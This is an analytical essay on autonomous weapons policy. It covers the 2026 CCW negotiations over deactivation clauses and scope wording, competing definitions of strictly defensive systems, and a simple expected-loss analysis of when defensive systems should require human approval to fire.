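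Both American proposals depend on the word "feasible". The delegation explained that some measures are always necessary, such as assessing the expected effects of an attack, while stopping a weapon in operation is sometimes impossible. An artillery shell, for example, cannot be stopped once fired. The harder case is a munition built without a data link because the link would have cost money or exposed the weapon to jamming. If feasibility depends only on the equipment available during the attack, the proposals do not cover the designer's decision to omit the link. The Pentagon's own directive is firmer on this point, since its duty to end an engagement outside the intended limits has no exception for feasibility.

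China proposed that developers should build in appropriate deactivation and self-destruct capabilities "as needed". It pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. The proposal usefully addresses development, when engineers can still add an abort function cheaply. But "as needed" would let a state decide that a particular weapon needed neither capability, which is hard to reconcile with China's concern about weapons that nobody can terminate.

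| Wording | When the weapon should stop | Would a timer alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | In a "timely" way | Yes |
| US proposal on deactivation | When it no longer serves its military purpose, if feasible | Probably |
| US proposal on engagements | As the law on attacks requires, if feasible | Only if nothing better was feasible |
| Chinese proposal | Left open | Yes, if the state considered it appropriate |

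States also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Canada, Israel and Australia did not want a list that applied in every situation. Sri Lanka wanted mandatory minimum standards, and Bangladesh warned that loose wording could turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary, though their details could vary. It noted that the deactivation clause was already modest because it required only that people be able to deactivate a weapon, not that they always do so.

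The December draft also included a measure that would have affected how people stop a weapon: a limit on the number of engagements it may undertake autonomously. The chair's September suggestions left this limit out. Denmark welcomed the omission, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC opposed it. Norway called such a limit, followed by fresh authorisation, a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intentions. It is also one of the few safeguards that would work for both a missile battery and a munition that has lost its communications link.

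The other measure was meant to prevent a weapon from substantially changing its own mission parameters without human authorisation. Without such a rule, software could extend its own search time or redraw its boundary, making the limits set before launch largely ineffective. Belgium pointed out that the human who approved the change could be someone at the manufacturer, and suggested requiring approval from a person operating the system. Israel preferred to prohibit only changes that would violate the law, because lawful updates might happen within set limits without human involvement.

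### The final report

The group adopted its report by consensus after the last day of negotiations ran past midnight. Human Rights Watch called the result "significantly watered down" and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

Dropping design and development from an instrument's scope matters most for stopping a weapon, because a crew can hold fire in the middle of a battle but cannot add a data link or a firing cut-out. An instrument that covers only the use of weapons applies to the people with the fewest options left.

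It is unclear whether the deactivation clause survived the last changes and, if so, in what wording. When In den Bosch presented a revised draft on 3 September, he explained changes to several of the measures on human control but did not mention deactivation, according to another United Nations transcript. A few hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye was still discussing the measure on mission parameters, which had stood next to the deactivation clause, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the things the final version lost. Some version of the clause therefore probably remained, but this evidence is indirect. Anyone relying on the clause should check the adopted report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

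Even if the clause survived, it did not create a legal duty. The group recommended only that the CCW states consider and endorse its elements, without prejudice to later discussions. Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated that the elements created no new obligations and that the references to control and human judgement did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Other governments may read the report differently, but Türkiye was able to support the text on this narrow reading.

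### Two more years of talks

The next decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules by then, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent. But the CCW takes such decisions by consensus, so a majority cannot force the others to negotiate.

At a preparatory meeting in September, Austria argued for starting at once. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the report at the last minute. Austria also warned that another mandate only to discuss would not settle the questions the group had left open.

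Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans on autonomous weapons. It said human control was important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form and method of that control. On this view, Russia could decide for itself whether a munition needed an abort function. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. They could if they aim better than the alternative, but that is not a reason to leave out a way of stopping them.

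The United States has also opposed a new binding treaty because it considers existing law enough, but it was more flexible than Russia on the content. American diplomats offered detailed wording on cancelling engagements, and on 3 September they called the revised draft a good basis for further discussion, provided that it stated the law accurately.

The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to keep the draft's practical measures on human control and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also proposed limiting the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time but returns to civilian use before the strike. If a weapon may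 attack only tanks, nobody has to call it off when the bus changes role. The restriction would therefore reduce the number of attacks that somebody has to abort, but it would not help if the computer mistook a bus for a tank.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. As Anews reported, the states gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026.

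The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately. It pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly the month before. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but under the CCW's consensus rule a single state could still block a binding protocol when the two years are over.

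## What counts as a strictly defensive system?

No accepted definition separates strictly defensive weapons from other autonomous weapons. Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed tests based on a weapon's targets, its location, its range and what makes it fire. None of these tests works well by itself, because some include weapons that few people would call defensive and others exclude weapons that plainly are. The law of war does not help much, because it counts defensive fire as an attack too.

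### The American exemption of 2012

The best-known test comes from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The 2012 version exempted some defences from the senior review it required for most autonomous weapons. To qualify, a weapon had to have human supervision and could not select humans as targets. It also had to be used for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, protecting either a crewed installation or the crewed platform that carried it, such as a ship or tank.

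Phalanx fits this description well. The Harpy does not, because after launch it flies off to search for radars without supervision. A border gun that selects people as targets also falls outside the exemption, so it would need the senior review, but the directive would not ban it.

The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon, so a gun could be exempt on a warship but need a review if the Navy mounted it on a drone to hunt for enemy boats. Regional commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that go beyond the exemption.

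### The wider exemption of 2023

The 2023 directive replaced the ban on human targets with a requirement that the targets be "materiel". The US military's dictionary has long defined this term to include ships, tanks and aircraft, so an exempt system can still fire at a crewed bomber.

The Department of Defense also extended the exemption to networked defence, in which the weapon need not be at the installation or on the platform it protects. A supervised missile battery on a hill 15 km from an air base now clearly qualifies. The battery may detect attackers earlier from there, but its operator may be too far away to disconnect the launcher by hand. Scharre and Horowitz had considered this physical access an important safeguard.

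The largest change was a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" against materiel targets. This exemption does not require the defence to be local, or the attack to be time-critical or a saturation attack. An automatic defence for an uncrewed vessel therefore has to meet fewer conditions than one for a crewed ship, and the directive does not explain why.

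Suppose an armed drone is escorting another drone on its way to bomb an enemy airfield. On the way, the escort destroys an enemy radar that has begun to track the bomber. If an operator supervises the escort, the wording appears to exempt it, because the radar is materiel and the escort is defending a deployed drone. But the two drones are carrying out an attack deep in enemy territory. Pentagon lawyers may read the exemption more narrowly, but its text does not limit the protected vehicle's mission.

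### What the exemption leaves in place

The exemption waives only the senior review. The directive's other requirements, including those on testing and deactivation, still apply. The service that buys the weapon must certify that its operators have the necessary training, and it must have lawyers review the weapon. Acquisition rules must also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption.

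Still, the exemption removes some scrutiny from outside the service that wants the weapon. For other autonomous weapons, the senior officials verify before development that the design and the plans for its use account for risks to "non-targets", such as an airliner near a missile battery. The general rules require designers to reduce failures and their consequences but do not include this check. The directive's glossary also does not define "local defence", "time-critical" or "saturation", so the officials who decide whether a weapon is exempt have considerable freedom.

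### Definitions from critics of autonomous weapons

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, puts automatic defences in a separate category of weapons that "sense and react to military objects", or SARMO. They intercept fast-moving objects such as missiles, shells and mortar rounds by repeating a small set of pre-programmed actions. He also requires them to stay on a fixed base, which may be a ship, and to operate where there is little risk to civilians. People must switch them on after detecting a specific threat and stand ready to shut them down.

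Sharkey's category is narrower than the Pentagon's exemption. It would include a gun that protects a base from mortar fire, but probably not a Patriot battery in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends partly on its surroundings, so the same ship's gun could qualify in the middle of the ocean but not near a busy port.

Human Rights Watch took a similar but more hesitant view in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It classed systems such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome as automatic rather than fully autonomous. It argued that they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they were stationary, defensive and designed to destroy munitions. But it reported doubts about how well people could supervise them, and called for further study.

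In July 2015, artificial intelligence and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet certain criteria. The word "offensive" implied that the signatories would accept some automatic defences, but the letter did not define the term. This may have helped attract signatures, since people could support the letter without agreeing on whether a missile battery or an anti-radar drone counted as offensive.

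### Objects instead of people

Targeting only objects does not make a weapon strictly defensive, even though engineers can check this criterion fairly easily by examining the weapon's sensors and the list of targets in its software. The Harpy targets only radars, but its purpose is to attack an enemy's air defences, and a country could use it to start a war. It could also harm people, because a radar may have a crew beside it.

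The test excludes border sentry guns, even though they are defensive in the ordinary sense. Such a gun stays on its owner's side of the border and can shoot only at what comes within range, but the person approaching may be a soldier, a defector or a lost farmer. Samsung developed one such gun, the SGR-A1, for South Korea's border with the North. Reports differ on whether it could fire without a person's approval.

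The ban on human targets is still useful because it excludes targets that are harder to identify. A computer can tell a rocket from its surroundings far more reliably than it can tell a soldier from a farmer. But the ban doesn't establish whether a weapon is defensive.

### Fixed position and short range

A border sentry gun also shows the weakness of requiring a fixed position, because it never moves but may still shoot a civilian. A strict reading of the requirement excludes Phalanx and Trophy, which travel with the ships and tanks they protect. Sharkey avoids this by counting a moving ship as a fixed base. But the rule then barely restricts where the weapon goes, since the ship can sail into another country's waters.

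Range is a better guide to the risk to bystanders. A gun that reaches 3.6 km covers about 41 square kilometres, while a missile that reaches 100 km (an illustrative figure) covers about 31,400, roughly 770 times as much. The larger area is likely to contain many more airliners and friendly aircraft. But a strict limit on range would exclude Patriot and the longer-range missiles on Aegis ships, which armed forces use to defend cities and fleets.

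A short range can also put the danger close to people, including those the system is supposed to help. Trophy can endanger infantry beside the tank or, in a town, passing civilians. On a crewed tank with a supervising operator, it appears to meet every condition of the American exemption. Although it is about as defensive as a weapon can be, its crew still needs a way to put part of it on standby.

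### An attack already under way

The most natural test is whether a weapon responds to an attack that has already begun. This is easy to judge when a ship fires at an incoming missile a few kilometres away, but harder when interceptor drones fly forward to hunt for attackers.

Suppose an interceptor patrols 50 km in front of a town and meets an attack drone flying at 180 km/h. The attack has begun, but the drone needs about 17 more minutes to reach the town. A supervisor has far more time than a ship's crew facing an anti-ship missile, so this attack is hardly time-critical. However, 200 such drones coming at once could still count as a saturation attack.

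The interceptor might instead find a reconnaissance drone, which isn't attacking anything but may be spotting targets for artillery. It might also find the truck that launches the enemy's drones. Destroying the truck could prevent the next attack, but it would be a strike on a ground target in enemy territory. The interceptor might need only a new entry in its target list to switch from intercepting drones to striking trucks.

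The American wording leaves this case unresolved because it exempts the "static defense" of installations, and "static" could describe either the base, which is fixed, or the weapon, which moves.

The test also depends on the computer correctly identifying an attack. According to Hawley, the Patriot system that shot down the American Hornet in 2003 was responding to a ballistic missile that did not exist. A rule that permits automatic fire only against an attack under way can stop commanders from sending a weapon to look for targets, but it would still have permitted that launch, because the computer had reported such an attack.

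### A limited time

A time limit does not make a weapon defensive. A Harpy that searches for only ten minutes is still an attack weapon, and a defensive battery guarding a city may have to stay on for months.

Sharkey's rule that people should switch the system on only after detecting a threat is stricter, but it reduces the time left to respond. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, a missile flying at 900 metres a second arrives 31 seconds after it crosses the horizon. If the crew needs ten seconds to switch the system on, it loses about a third of its warning time. The crew could switch the system on earlier if intelligence suggests an attack is likely, but then it would not be waiting for a specific threat.

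Time limits are more useful for keeping a human decision up to date. At the United Nations talks in Geneva, Brazil raised the case of munitions that an operator directs at a specific target but then loiter for hours or even days. According to a United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, Brazil argued that circumstances could change so much in that time that such a munition would pose practically the same problems as an autonomous weapon. It proposed that a munition should fall outside the text only if the operator also determines the time and circumstances of the engagement.

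According to a United Nations transcript, China replied the next day that passively activated weapons had existed since the First World War and that their operators cannot know in advance when the weapons will engage. A sea mine, for example, can lie in place for months and explode only when a ship approaches, and it works the same way whether its owner laid it to protect a harbour or to block an enemy's.

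### Design or capability

The Geneva talks had to settle which weapons a future instrument might cover. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, using such a system only to destroy objects did not exclude it from this description.

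At the final session, several states wanted the text to refer to what a weapon was designed for. China proposed adding that these weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", arguing that intended use is crucial to defining and reviewing a weapon. India also preferred "designed to" but did not insist on it.

China's wording would have excluded both Phalanx, which is designed to destroy missiles, and the Harpy, which is designed to destroy radars. Norway objected that such a text would cover only weapons meant for use against people. The Israeli and Indian wording would probably have excluded neither weapon, since their designers intended them to select their own targets. That wording would have mattered more for a weapon that could select its own targets but whose makers intended an operator to select them.

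Switzerland warned that the phrase "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove". This objection is persuasive, because a manufacturer can describe its product as defensive and a software update can later give it new targets. But capability can also be hard to prove, because an outsider may need to examine a weapon's software to know whether it can select targets alone, and governments rarely allow that. Türkiye stated on the last day that nothing in the report should require states to share source code.

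Czechia came closest to asking for a defensive exemption. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session on 31 August, it wanted to avoid interpretations that would automatically cover defences against incoming "material threats" under strict time constraints. Its examples were air and missile defence and active protection systems for vehicles. Czechia also wanted to distinguish setting criteria in advance from determining a specific target. That distinction does not help its case, because in an automatic defence mode people set the criteria and the computer picks the target.

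Norway understood why some states wanted to leave existing systems such as close-in guns out of the description, but saw no harm in including them, because the description creates no obligations by itself and, in Norway's view, these guns raise no particular concerns about human control. The point about human control is more convincing for a gun that reaches a few kilometres than for a missile battery, given that Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

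### What the chair recorded

That afternoon, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a revision without the word "can". The next morning, Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium supported restoring it, while Israel preferred to leave it out. On 3 September, In den Bosch asked delegations not to discuss the paragraph in the open reading because he was still working on it, according to another United Nations transcript.

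On 4 September, hours before the group adopted its report, he read an understanding into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its makers intended it for or what it mainly does. He said the group had not adopted proposals that referred instead to a system's purpose or "primary function".

He did not name the states behind these proposals. China, Israel and India had argued publicly for wording based on design, so he probably meant at least some of them. It is unclear who proposed "primary function". It may have come from the informal consultations, where states did much of the work on this paragraph.

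The chair's record suggests that automatic defence modes fall within the description. He explained that a system is not excluded if it chooses its own targets from a category or class, such as "any object approaching faster than 600 metres a second", but is excluded if the people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target or a specific group, such as a particular formation. Although the description is based on capability, whether a weapon meets it therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon. For example, a Patriot battery could fall outside the description when its operator selects each target, and inside it when the battery fires automatically.

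States can still create an exemption for defensive systems later. The drafts allowed future negotiators to include or exclude particular types of weapon, and Italy wanted to leave such exclusions to them. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on the text. These are all the parties to the convention, including the three that had argued for design-based wording.

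### Türkiye and self-protection

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that it read another paragraph, 36(d), as not ruling out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Earlier that week, Türkiye had said that some systems need limited autonomy to complete their mission or defend themselves when communications are poor or they are under electronic or cyber attack.

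Nobody disputed this reading from the floor, but other governments may not share it. The statement is also narrower than an exemption for defensive weapons, because it concerns what an autonomous weapon may do within limits that a person has already set and does not remove any weapon from the scope of the text.

Türkiye did not define "self-protection". A drone that turns away from a missile or jams its seeker is protecting itself without attacking anyone. The term could also cover a drone on a bombing mission that destroys the missile battery tracking it, or the armed escort in the American example. An instrument that allowed self-protection would need to specify whether that meant evasion, shooting down an incoming weapon or attacking the launcher.

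### What each test admits and misses

For each test, the first column of examples lists weapons or uses that can pass even though they endanger people nearby or are not clearly defensive. The second column lists defensive systems that fail.

| Criterion | What it admits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Targets are objects, not people | Anti-radar loitering munitions | Border sentry guns |
| Fixed position | Border sentry guns | Defences on ships and vehicles, if read strictly |
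| Short range | Vehicle protection near infantry, border sentry guns | Patriot and the longer-range missiles on Aegis ships |
| Response to an attack under way | Shots at false tracks, some interceptor drones that hunt forward | Interceptors used against reconnaissance drones |
| Limited duration | A loitering munition that searches for ten minutes | A battery that guards a city for months |
| Operator supervision | An attack drone whose operator has a veto | A defence designed to fire without a supervisor |
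| Protection of crewed bases and platforms | The defences of a warship on its way to attack | Defences for uncrewed vessels |
| Protection of uncrewed vehicles | Armed escorts on a bombing mission | Defences for crewed bases and platforms, unless another exemption covers them |

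## Should defensive systems need human approval for each engagement?

A sensible rule would require human approval for some engagements but not others, depending mainly on how much time the crew has and whether the target could have people in it. Ships and bases would lose much of their protection against fast missiles and large volleys if a person had to approve every shot. But exempting every weapon that its owner calls defensive would include systems that can bring down airliners.

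### The argument from time

The main argument for an exemption is that some attacks leave no time for approval. Deveraux (2026) writes in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, that this is why armed forces have long accepted automatic defences as a necessity.

Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls Phalanx directly and switches on its automatic mode only when more threats arrive than a person can track and engage. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, considers the gun's record safe over several decades, including its recent use against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. That is a little generous, given the accidents involving the Jarrett and the Yugiri, but two accidents are few for a gun that entered service in 1980.

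Adding a person can make the result worse. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre compares automatic defence to chess. When he wrote in 2016, a person working with a chess program could play better than the program alone, but in fast games, with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and sometimes introduced mistakes. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a chess program always has the correct positions of the pieces, whereas a radar may show a friendly jet as a missile. A person with a radio and a list of returning aircraft could correct that error in 30 seconds.

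The argument from time also applies only to engagements that are this short. In the earlier example, an operator had three seconds to judge the faster missile but 51 seconds to judge the slower one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Speed is therefore a good reason to exempt certain attacks from approval, but not everything that a defensive weapon might fire at.

Deveraux himself expects military analysts to make the same argument for offensive weapons as battles get faster. If speed alone justified an exemption, a manufacturer could get one for an attack drone by making it faster.

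### Targets and boundaries

Supporters of an exemption also point out that automatic defences shoot at objects. A missile cannot surrender or be a civilian, so targeting one is a simpler task for a computer than targeting a person. Deveraux adds that when one drone destroys another, an army loses expendable equipment and nobody dies.

In their 2021 article *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people should choose the targets of most weapons. But they consider Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome much less troubling than the Harpy, as long as the two defensive systems fire only at incoming shells and missiles.

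Missiles share the sky with aircraft, which complicates automatic defence. Besides Iran Air 655, Bode and Watts examine the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Surface-to-air missiles destroyed both airliners, killing 474 people. These cases show that civilian aircraft fly within reach of active air defences. They are weaker evidence for requiring human approval, because people decided to fire in both cases, as they had on the Vincennes.

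Limits on place and time should reduce the danger. Deveraux wants commanders to define where an autonomous weapon may operate and to plan around friendly aircraft. But the area that counts as defended can grow. In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed new guidance on drones near American bases. *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith, 2026) reports that the guidance removed limits that had tied defensive action to a base's boundary. The general who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force explained that unauthorised drones are a surveillance threat even before they reach the perimeter.

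Letting a commander act before a drone crosses the fence is reasonable, since waiting may leave little time. The guidance also does not authorise automatic fire. Still, if a circular base with a radius of 1 km began to defend the 2 km beyond its fence as well, the defended area would grow ninefold without any change to the weapon.

Deveraux takes the idea further by imagining a future defence, a "drone bubble" of cheap drones that fly into enemy aircraft, above an important site or ahead of advancing troops. An operator on the ground would supervise the drones on a tablet and could stop the mission. If the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun, its commander could release the operator from supervising the drones and let them continue alone.

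The bubble would protect soldiers, but it would also move into enemy territory with them. Deveraux says it could hinder enemy air support as well as drones, so some of its targets might have crews. He also acknowledges that the bubble's drones may struggle to distinguish friend from foe, especially under electronic attack. The operator would be free to stop supervising mid-battle, when such a mistake may be most likely.

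### Judgement before activation

Horowitz argues that Phalanx involves human judgement even in its automatic mode. A commander authorises the use of the gun to protect the ship, and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic. Horowitz would drop the phrase human "in the loop" because it suggests continuous control, which even many ordinary guided weapons lack.

Deveraux develops this into a set of conditions. An army should certify the people who use autonomous weapons, specify which commanders may authorise them, restrict their targets and areas, and investigate what goes wrong. He suggests a formal database of mishaps like the one the US military uses for aviation safety. This would be useful whether or not each engagement needs human approval.

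However, this argument does not justify exempting only defensive systems, because Deveraux applies it to munitions that search for radars and command posts deep in enemy territory as well as to missile defence. He would define the loop so broadly, from design to mission planning, that every weapon would count as under human control. Human control therefore could not be a reason to treat defensive weapons differently.

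Amoroso and Tamburrini call autonomy within preset limits "boxed autonomy". They consider it insufficient unless the limits on space and time are so tight that one can trace each choice of target to a person. In their view, a commander can predict what a weapon will do only while the situation resembles the one the commander had in mind when activating it. That might be hours for a warship in an empty part of the ocean, but only a few minutes near a busy airport.

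Scharre recounts an incident from the 1999 Kosovo war in which the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where their headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the image from the weapon's sensor sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. People had exercised judgement before the launch, but on poor information, and the church was saved only because the officer could still intervene. This was an attack, not a defensive shot, and missile defence crews seldom get such a clear picture. But their information can be just as wrong when they switch on an automatic mode.

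Deveraux concedes to the critics that operators may trust the machine too much and that the speed of these systems can make human involvement less meaningful than armed forces claim. He cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such a system to a minotaur, with a machine as the head and people as the body. He concludes that commanders should concentrate on preparation, because people can do little after activation. That is right when a missile is three seconds away, but over an eight-hour watch people can do much more, such as switching off automatic mode when an airliner strays from its route.

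### Do old defences lower the standard for new weapons?

Bode and Watts worry about the precedent that air defence systems set, as well as the risk of another shootdown. They count at least 89 militaries with these systems and argue that decades of use have gradually made it seem normal for operators to mostly supervise the systems rather than actively control them, as they once did. Governments never openly decided that this amount of control was enough, but Bode and Watts fear that negotiators will accept it as the standard for other autonomous weapons simply because it is familiar.

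Deveraux's monograph gives this concern some support. He presents the long acceptance of Patriot and Aegis as a precedent for letting machines use lethal force without direct human supervision, then describes future missions that include attacks. He also observes that automatic defence remains uncontroversial despite several well-known incidents that killed friendly forces and civilians.

There is also evidence that a military may not accept the same freedom in an attack weapon even when automatic defences are common. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount the history of the Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile that could search for targets by itself in an area its operator had chosen. The original version had only this autonomous mode. Automatic defences were common by the time of the war in Afghanistan, but the British found the mode incompatible with the rules for using force there, so the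 Royal Air Force asked for a modified missile whose operator could select the target with a laser.

Neither a single case nor the study by Bode and Watts can settle the question. The study provides good evidence that people have handed more tasks to machines. It is harder to show that this lowered standards for other weapons, because armed forces might have wanted more autonomy in attack weapons anyway.

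Their main remedy is for states to be open about how people actually operate these systems, so that others can examine the practice. This would help in either case, but a complete exemption would make such openness less likely. A government could accept automatic fire against missiles and still have to report how often it uses automatic mode and what mistakes occur.

### When is firing the better choice?

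A simple calculation can clarify what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that an approaching object is a real threat with probability *p*. Let *L* be the loss that firing prevents if the threat is real, and *W* the loss from a wrong shot if it is not. Holding fire costs *p* × *L* on average, and firing costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Firing is better when:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

This resembles the earlier rule for aborting an attack, except that *p* is now the chance that the threat is real. The table measures losses in lives.

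| Situation | *W* | *L* | Fire if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong shot would hit a two-seat jet | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| A wrong shot would hit an airliner | 290 | 100 | 0.74 |
| The same, but firing would save 1,000 people | 290 | 1,000 | 0.22 |
| A wrong shot would hit an airliner, and an interceptor stops only half of real missiles | 290 | 50 | 0.85 |

How sure a crew needs to be before firing, even on the same ship with the same weapon, depends greatly on what else might be in the sky. If the only possible mistake is to shoot down a two-seat jet, the crew should fire when the chance of a real missile is only a little above 2 per cent. If the object might be an airliner with 290 people on board, as on Iran Air 655, the crew needs to be about 74 per cent sure that it is a missile.

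Deveraux argues that a unit about to be overrun needs less certainty before it fires than one planning an attack near civilians. The third row supports him, because the threshold is lower when firing would save more people. In the last row, though, a poor interceptor saves fewer people, so a crew using one should be more cautious about firing.

If an object is not a missile, crews rarely know what it is. Suppose one false alarm in ten is an airliner carrying 290 people and the others are two-seat jets. The average loss from a wrong shot is then 0.1 × 290 + 0.9 × 2, or about 31 lives, and the threshold for firing is 0.24. A commander who closes the airspace to airliners reduces the threshold to 0.02, which makes quick firing much easier to justify.

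In the earlier illustration based on Patriot's experience in Iraq, there were nine real missiles and about four false alarms, which suggests that *p* might be about 69 per cent in practice. This would justify firing if the objects causing the false alarms were two-seat jets, but not if they were airliners. With 200 real missiles and the same number of false alarms, *p* would be 98 per cent, which would justify firing in both cases.

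### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the decision as a choice between firing now and never firing, but the crew can often wait. A short delay might have saved the Tornado. If waiting ten more seconds would not reduce the chance of hitting a real missile, a crew should wait, even when *p* is already above the threshold.

A crew that skips an easy check could breach its legal duty to verify a target, even if firing was expected to save more lives than it took. The law also compares harm to civilians with military advantage, rather than adding up the lives on both sides.

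The formula also counts the deaths of a sailor and an airline passenger equally, although the sailor accepted some risk and the passenger did not. Many people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. If each passenger's death counted three times as much as a sailor's, the threshold in the airliner example would rise from 0.74 to 0.90. A captain might reply that they have a special duty to their own crew, which would lower the threshold.

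A wrong shot also wastes an interceptor. Defense Daily's *Hegseth Moves To Speed C-UAS Use In The Homeland, Expands JIATF’s Roles* reports an October 2026 estimate by the Congressional Budget Office that the United States has lost between half and two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025. When stocks are that low, a shot at a false track may leave a city without protection a week later. A full calculation would include this in *W*.

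The most serious weakness is that nobody knows the value of *p*. The crew that fired at the Tornado presumably thought it was close to 1. A computer can make the same mistake repeatedly, so a bad rule may do much more harm than one bad shot. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the total harm a system could do before a person corrects it. This depends on the task, the surroundings and the time until someone intervenes.

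### Is a person's check worth the delay?

The threshold indicates when to fire, but people disagree about whether an operator should have to approve each shot. Requiring approval prevents some mistaken shots, and it can also let a real missile through if the operator is too slow or wrongly refuses to fire.

Let *c* be the share of mistaken shots that the operator catches, and *m* the share of real missiles that get through only because of the approval step. Approval saves lives on average when:

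*m* < *c* × (1 − *p*) × *W* / (*p* × *L*)

Suppose the operator catches half of all mistaken shots and each real missile that gets through would kill 100 people. Requiring approval would then do more harm than good if it let through a larger share of real missiles than the table shows.

| If a wrong shot would hit | Few attacks (*p* = 0.69) | Heavy attack (*p* = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| A two-seat jet | 0.4% | 0.02% |
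| An airliner with 290 people | 65% | 3% |

In a heavy attack, approval is worthwhile only if it lets hardly any real missiles through. In the earlier example of eight missiles arriving together, a single operator ran out of time for three, or 38 per cent, which is far above either limit for a heavy attack. When attacks are rare and airliners are nearby, approval could be slow and still save lives. An operator would also be unlikely to run out of time with only one object to judge.

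The top row's apparently strong case for automatic fire partly reflects the numbers chosen. One missile does not usually kill 100 people, and an armed force that repeatedly shot down its own jets would soon struggle to fight. The assumption that operators catch half of all mistakes may also be too generous, particularly in a heavy attack. A lower figure would make approval less useful without making the automatic mode any safer.

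### Four possible rules

Armed forces could choose between at least four rules for a defensive system.

| Rule | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every shot | Few objects, long warning, busy airspace | Too slow for fast missiles and volleys |
| Automatic fire with a veto | Many incoming missiles, with some time to supervise | The first wrong shot may come before anyone objects |
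| Automatic fire only in set places and times | Airspace that commanders can keep clear | A lost airliner or a friendly jet may enter |
| Approval only for tracks that could carry people | Raids that mix missiles with slower aircraft | Depends on sorting the tracks correctly |

Requiring human approval for every shot can limit repeated mistakes. Suppose a faulty rule makes a battery target a friendly aircraft every 20 seconds, and the supervisor needs a minute to realise what is happening. A supervisor who can only veto shots would stop the battery after it had fired three times. Requiring approval makes the battery wait before each shot, but this protects the second and third aircraft only if the supervisor becomes suspicious after the first and stops approving.

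Requiring approval can also be unfair to operators. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to remain responsible for each attack, partly so that courts can punish war crimes. They argue that without enough human control, the commander and everyone else involved could plausibly blame the machine's unexpected behaviour. But an operator who has three seconds to press "approve" becomes responsible without a fair chance to decide. Bode and Watts similarly write that the operators of today's air defences are unintentionally "set up to fail". In such cases it would be more honest to hold the commander responsible for turning on the automatic mode.

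Limiting automatic fire to set places and times makes the commander's responsibility clearer. A commander could allow it for two hours in a sector closed to air traffic, then require a new decision. But this protects aircraft only if the closure keeps them out, and it gives no protection to a damaged friendly jet that has to return through the sector.

A defensive system makes better use of the operator's time if it needs approval only for objects that could carry people, as in the earlier rule based on height and speed. Suppose a raid contains 40 objects and the operator needs ten seconds to judge each. Judging them all would take nearly seven minutes. If 36 are too fast and low to be aircraft, the system can fire at those automatically and leave the other four to the operator, who needs only 40 seconds.

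The system should sort objects by measurements from more than one sensor, not by the label that the computer has given a track. If the measurements conflict or are missing, the system should treat the object as one that could carry people.

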